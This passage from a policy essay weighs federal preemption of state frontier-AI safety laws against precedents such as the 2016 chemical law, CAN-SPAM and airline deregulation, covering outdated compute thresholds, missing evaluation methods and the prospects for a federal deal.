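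The evidence for chemicals is no better. The survey of manufacturers from before the 2016 law shows that conflicting state rules were a common complaint, but it did not estimate their cost. The industry's behavior is more informative. Chemical companies accepted fees, deadlines and mandatory reviews partly to escape state rules, which suggests that the patchwork cost them a substantial amount.

Differences between state laws appear to have added little cost for frontier AI companies so far. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, which asks for national rules, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "harmonized approaches". The industry's stronger argument concerns laws that states have not yet passed. Companies can reasonably want to prevent conflicting laws before they have to spend money complying with them, but nobody can say in advance how much preventing them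 is worth. Nobody has measured how much harm the state laws prevent either.

### Speed

Models improve so quickly that a federal rule may be out of date before a review of it ends. At the rate METR reports, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double about ten times during the pause in the chemical law.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 student note in the Washington University Law Review, shows how a fixed dollar threshold can become outdated. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. In 2024 the two thresholds picked out roughly the same models, but the note cites a projection that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold but could not have lowered the dollar one, so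 increasingly powerful models would have escaped the bill. If a federal ceiling contained the same mistake, no state could correct it.

A preemption clause can also outlive its purpose. *Obsolescent Preemption*, an article in the Texas Law Review, criticizes a 2023 decision in which a federal appeals court held that a federal energy conservation law preempted Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. The city meant the ban to fight climate change. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, state lawmakers similarly warned that the June 2026 draft would "tie the hands of lawmakers" during rapid technological change.

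State laws also go out of date, since they use a fixed computing threshold. A federal regulator with broad rulemaking power could update its standards faster than three legislatures can, if it does its job. EPA has had that kind of power since 2016, and in 2025 it was still revising its basic procedures for evaluating a chemical.

Three states enacted frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026, while Congress enacted none. That is an argument for leaving states free to act, but it doesn't distinguish AI from chemicals, where states also filled a federal gap. Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that many legislatures experimenting at once will find better ideas than one regulator would, and wants a federal floor for the gravest risks. But states have mostly copied one another on frontier models, and only the Illinois audit tests a substantially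 different idea. Opponents of preemption cannot easily claim both that the state laws are nearly identical and that they are valuable experiments. They can argue that states might need to experiment later, when models are more dangerous.

### No fixed list of uses and no agreed tests

EPA evaluated 53 separate uses of methylene chloride. No agency could list every use of a general-purpose AI model, because users keep finding new ones. If an AI law copied the chemical rule that federal action displaces state law only for the uses the agency considered, companies and states would keep arguing over which uses those were.

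Writing the override around types of catastrophic risk would avoid this problem, but those risks are harder to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. The proposal left CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies it would be measuring. The institute warned that preemption can take effect quickly while the evaluation system takes years to build, so for a time neither the state laws nor a working federal system would be in place.

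EPA started with far more than an AI regulator would. It had administered TSCA for forty years and already had well-established methods for testing whether a substance is toxic, yet it still finished nearly all its evaluations late.

A federal disclosure law depends less on the missing tests. A company can publish its safety plan and report incidents before anyone agrees on how to measure loss of control, and CSIS finds that the major developers already do much of what the state laws require. Congress could therefore replace state disclosure duties with equivalent federal ones fairly soon. It has much less reason to forbid state safety standards in exchange for federal tests that nobody has designed.

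The student note also lists the federal steamboat laws among early regulations that failed to prevent the harm they targeted. Congress passed one in 1838 and tried again in 1852 and 1871. If the first federal AI law is likely to need the same kind of correction, it would be a bad idea for that law to permanently ban state alternatives.

### Is the chemical law typical?

In a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress seldom preempts state law without a federal replacement and rarely takes over a whole policy area. The major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties, and they tend to pass after state rules begin to conflict but before those rules become entrenched. The 2016 chemical law fits this pattern in most respects.

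| Subject | What states had done | What Congress did | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, 1965–1967 | California set limits, and other states considered their own | Authorized federal limits, then overrode state ones two years later | California could seek waivers |
| Airline fares and routes, 1978 | Passed many kinds of aviation law | Reduced federal regulation and barred state rules on fares, routes and services | Airport zoning, pilot licensing and most other aviation law |
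| Nutrition labels, around 1990 | Many considered labeling bills | Set strict federal rules | Power to enforce the rules but not to change them |
| Commercial email, 2003 | California had passed a strict consent rule | Set a weaker national rule | Laws against false or deceptive messages |
| Genetically modified food labels, 2016 | Vermont required labels | Set a far weaker national standard | No labeling rules of their own |
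| Chemicals, 2016 | Dozens of states restricted or labeled some chemicals | Required EPA to evaluate chemicals and regulate dangerous ones | Older rules, information duties, and all rules on chemicals EPA has not reached |

The pause on state chemical rules is unusual because no earlier EPA chemical program displaced state rules before a federal rule existed. A pause on state AI laws would be just as hard to justify from past practice.

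The car and nutrition laws also handled some terms better than the chemical law did. California can still seek permission to exceed the federal car standards, and Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry adapted to two standards. No state appears to have asked for a waiver under the chemical law. On nutrition labels, the first Bush administration was skeptical of preemption until Congress wrote strict federal rules and let states enforce them.

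Supporters of light regulation often cite the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress wanted "maximum reliance on competitive market forces". The act freed fares and routes but kept federal regulation of flight safety, which Congress had given to a new aviation agency in 1958 after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft. Competition can lower excessive fares, but it does little to protect the victims of an AI catastrophe, who may never have bought the product. The act is a good precedent for preempting state rules on, say, AI pricing, if Congress decides that nobody should regulate it. It is a poor precedent for catastrophic risk, where most supporters of the 2025 moratorium themselves promised a federal framework later.

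The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is a better warning. California had passed a law requiring senders to get consent before sending commercial email. Before it could take effect, Congress adopted a national rule that let senders email anyone who had not asked them to stop, and overrode most state laws that expressly regulated commercial email. The federal rule was in place from the first day of preemption, but it was weaker than the California rule it displaced. Californians would have been helped only by a requirement that the federal rule be at least as strong as the state's, not by a requirement that preemption wait for a federal rule.

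Before the 2008 financial crisis, state regulators tried to police abusive lending. The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* cites this period as a more serious example of how aggressive federal preemption can undermine effective regulation.

### Should safety advocates have made a deal sooner?

Before the 2026 midterms, Leicht argued in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that people worried about frontier risk should accept somewhat broad preemption in return for narrow but strong federal safety rules. Public concern about AI was growing, but it was mostly about jobs and children. Leicht expected politicians to respond with laws that did nothing about catastrophic risk, while the industry spent money to defeat any safety clauses attached to them. Leicht also expected safety advocates to have less influence and a worse chance of a deal after the elections.

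The chemical negotiations give this argument some support, because backers of the 2015 Senate bill also feared that waiting for a better one would mean another twenty years without a law. But the prediction about AI has not held up so far. A month after the midterms, three serious frontier bills were before Congress, and none of them would preempt stronger state laws. Several things that Leicht did not foresee helped bring this about, including a model with alarming hacking skills and a government order that took another model off the market. But none of the three bills has passed, and any bill still needs votes from both parties in the Senate. If Congress passes nothing by 2028, Leicht's advice will look better.

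### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from chemicals | Does it hold for frontier AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| States should lose authority only when a federal rule is in force | Yes, more strongly | The AI regulator would be new and would have few agreed tests |
| A pause of several years leaves people unprotected | Yes, more strongly | AI can change much more than a chemical during the same review |
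| A weak federal rule can block a stronger state one | Yes | Congress did the same with email and food labels |
| A federal regulator will fall far behind its list | Only partly | It would have few companies to watch, though their models change often |
| Overriding state law use by use limits the loss | Not as written | A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses |
| Grandfather clauses preserve useful state rules | Much less | A banned solvent stays dangerous in the same way, but a law's definition of a dangerous model goes out of date |
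| Industry will accept real duties to escape a patchwork | Less certain | The state frontier laws are still nearly alike |

How much Congress can obtain depends partly on how much industry will concede, which is uncertain. Chemical companies faced dozens of state laws and customers who had lost confidence in their products. Frontier developers face three similar laws and may not concede much to be rid of them. They have more reason to make concessions for protection against stricter state laws in the future or another sudden order like the one that withdrew Fable 5.
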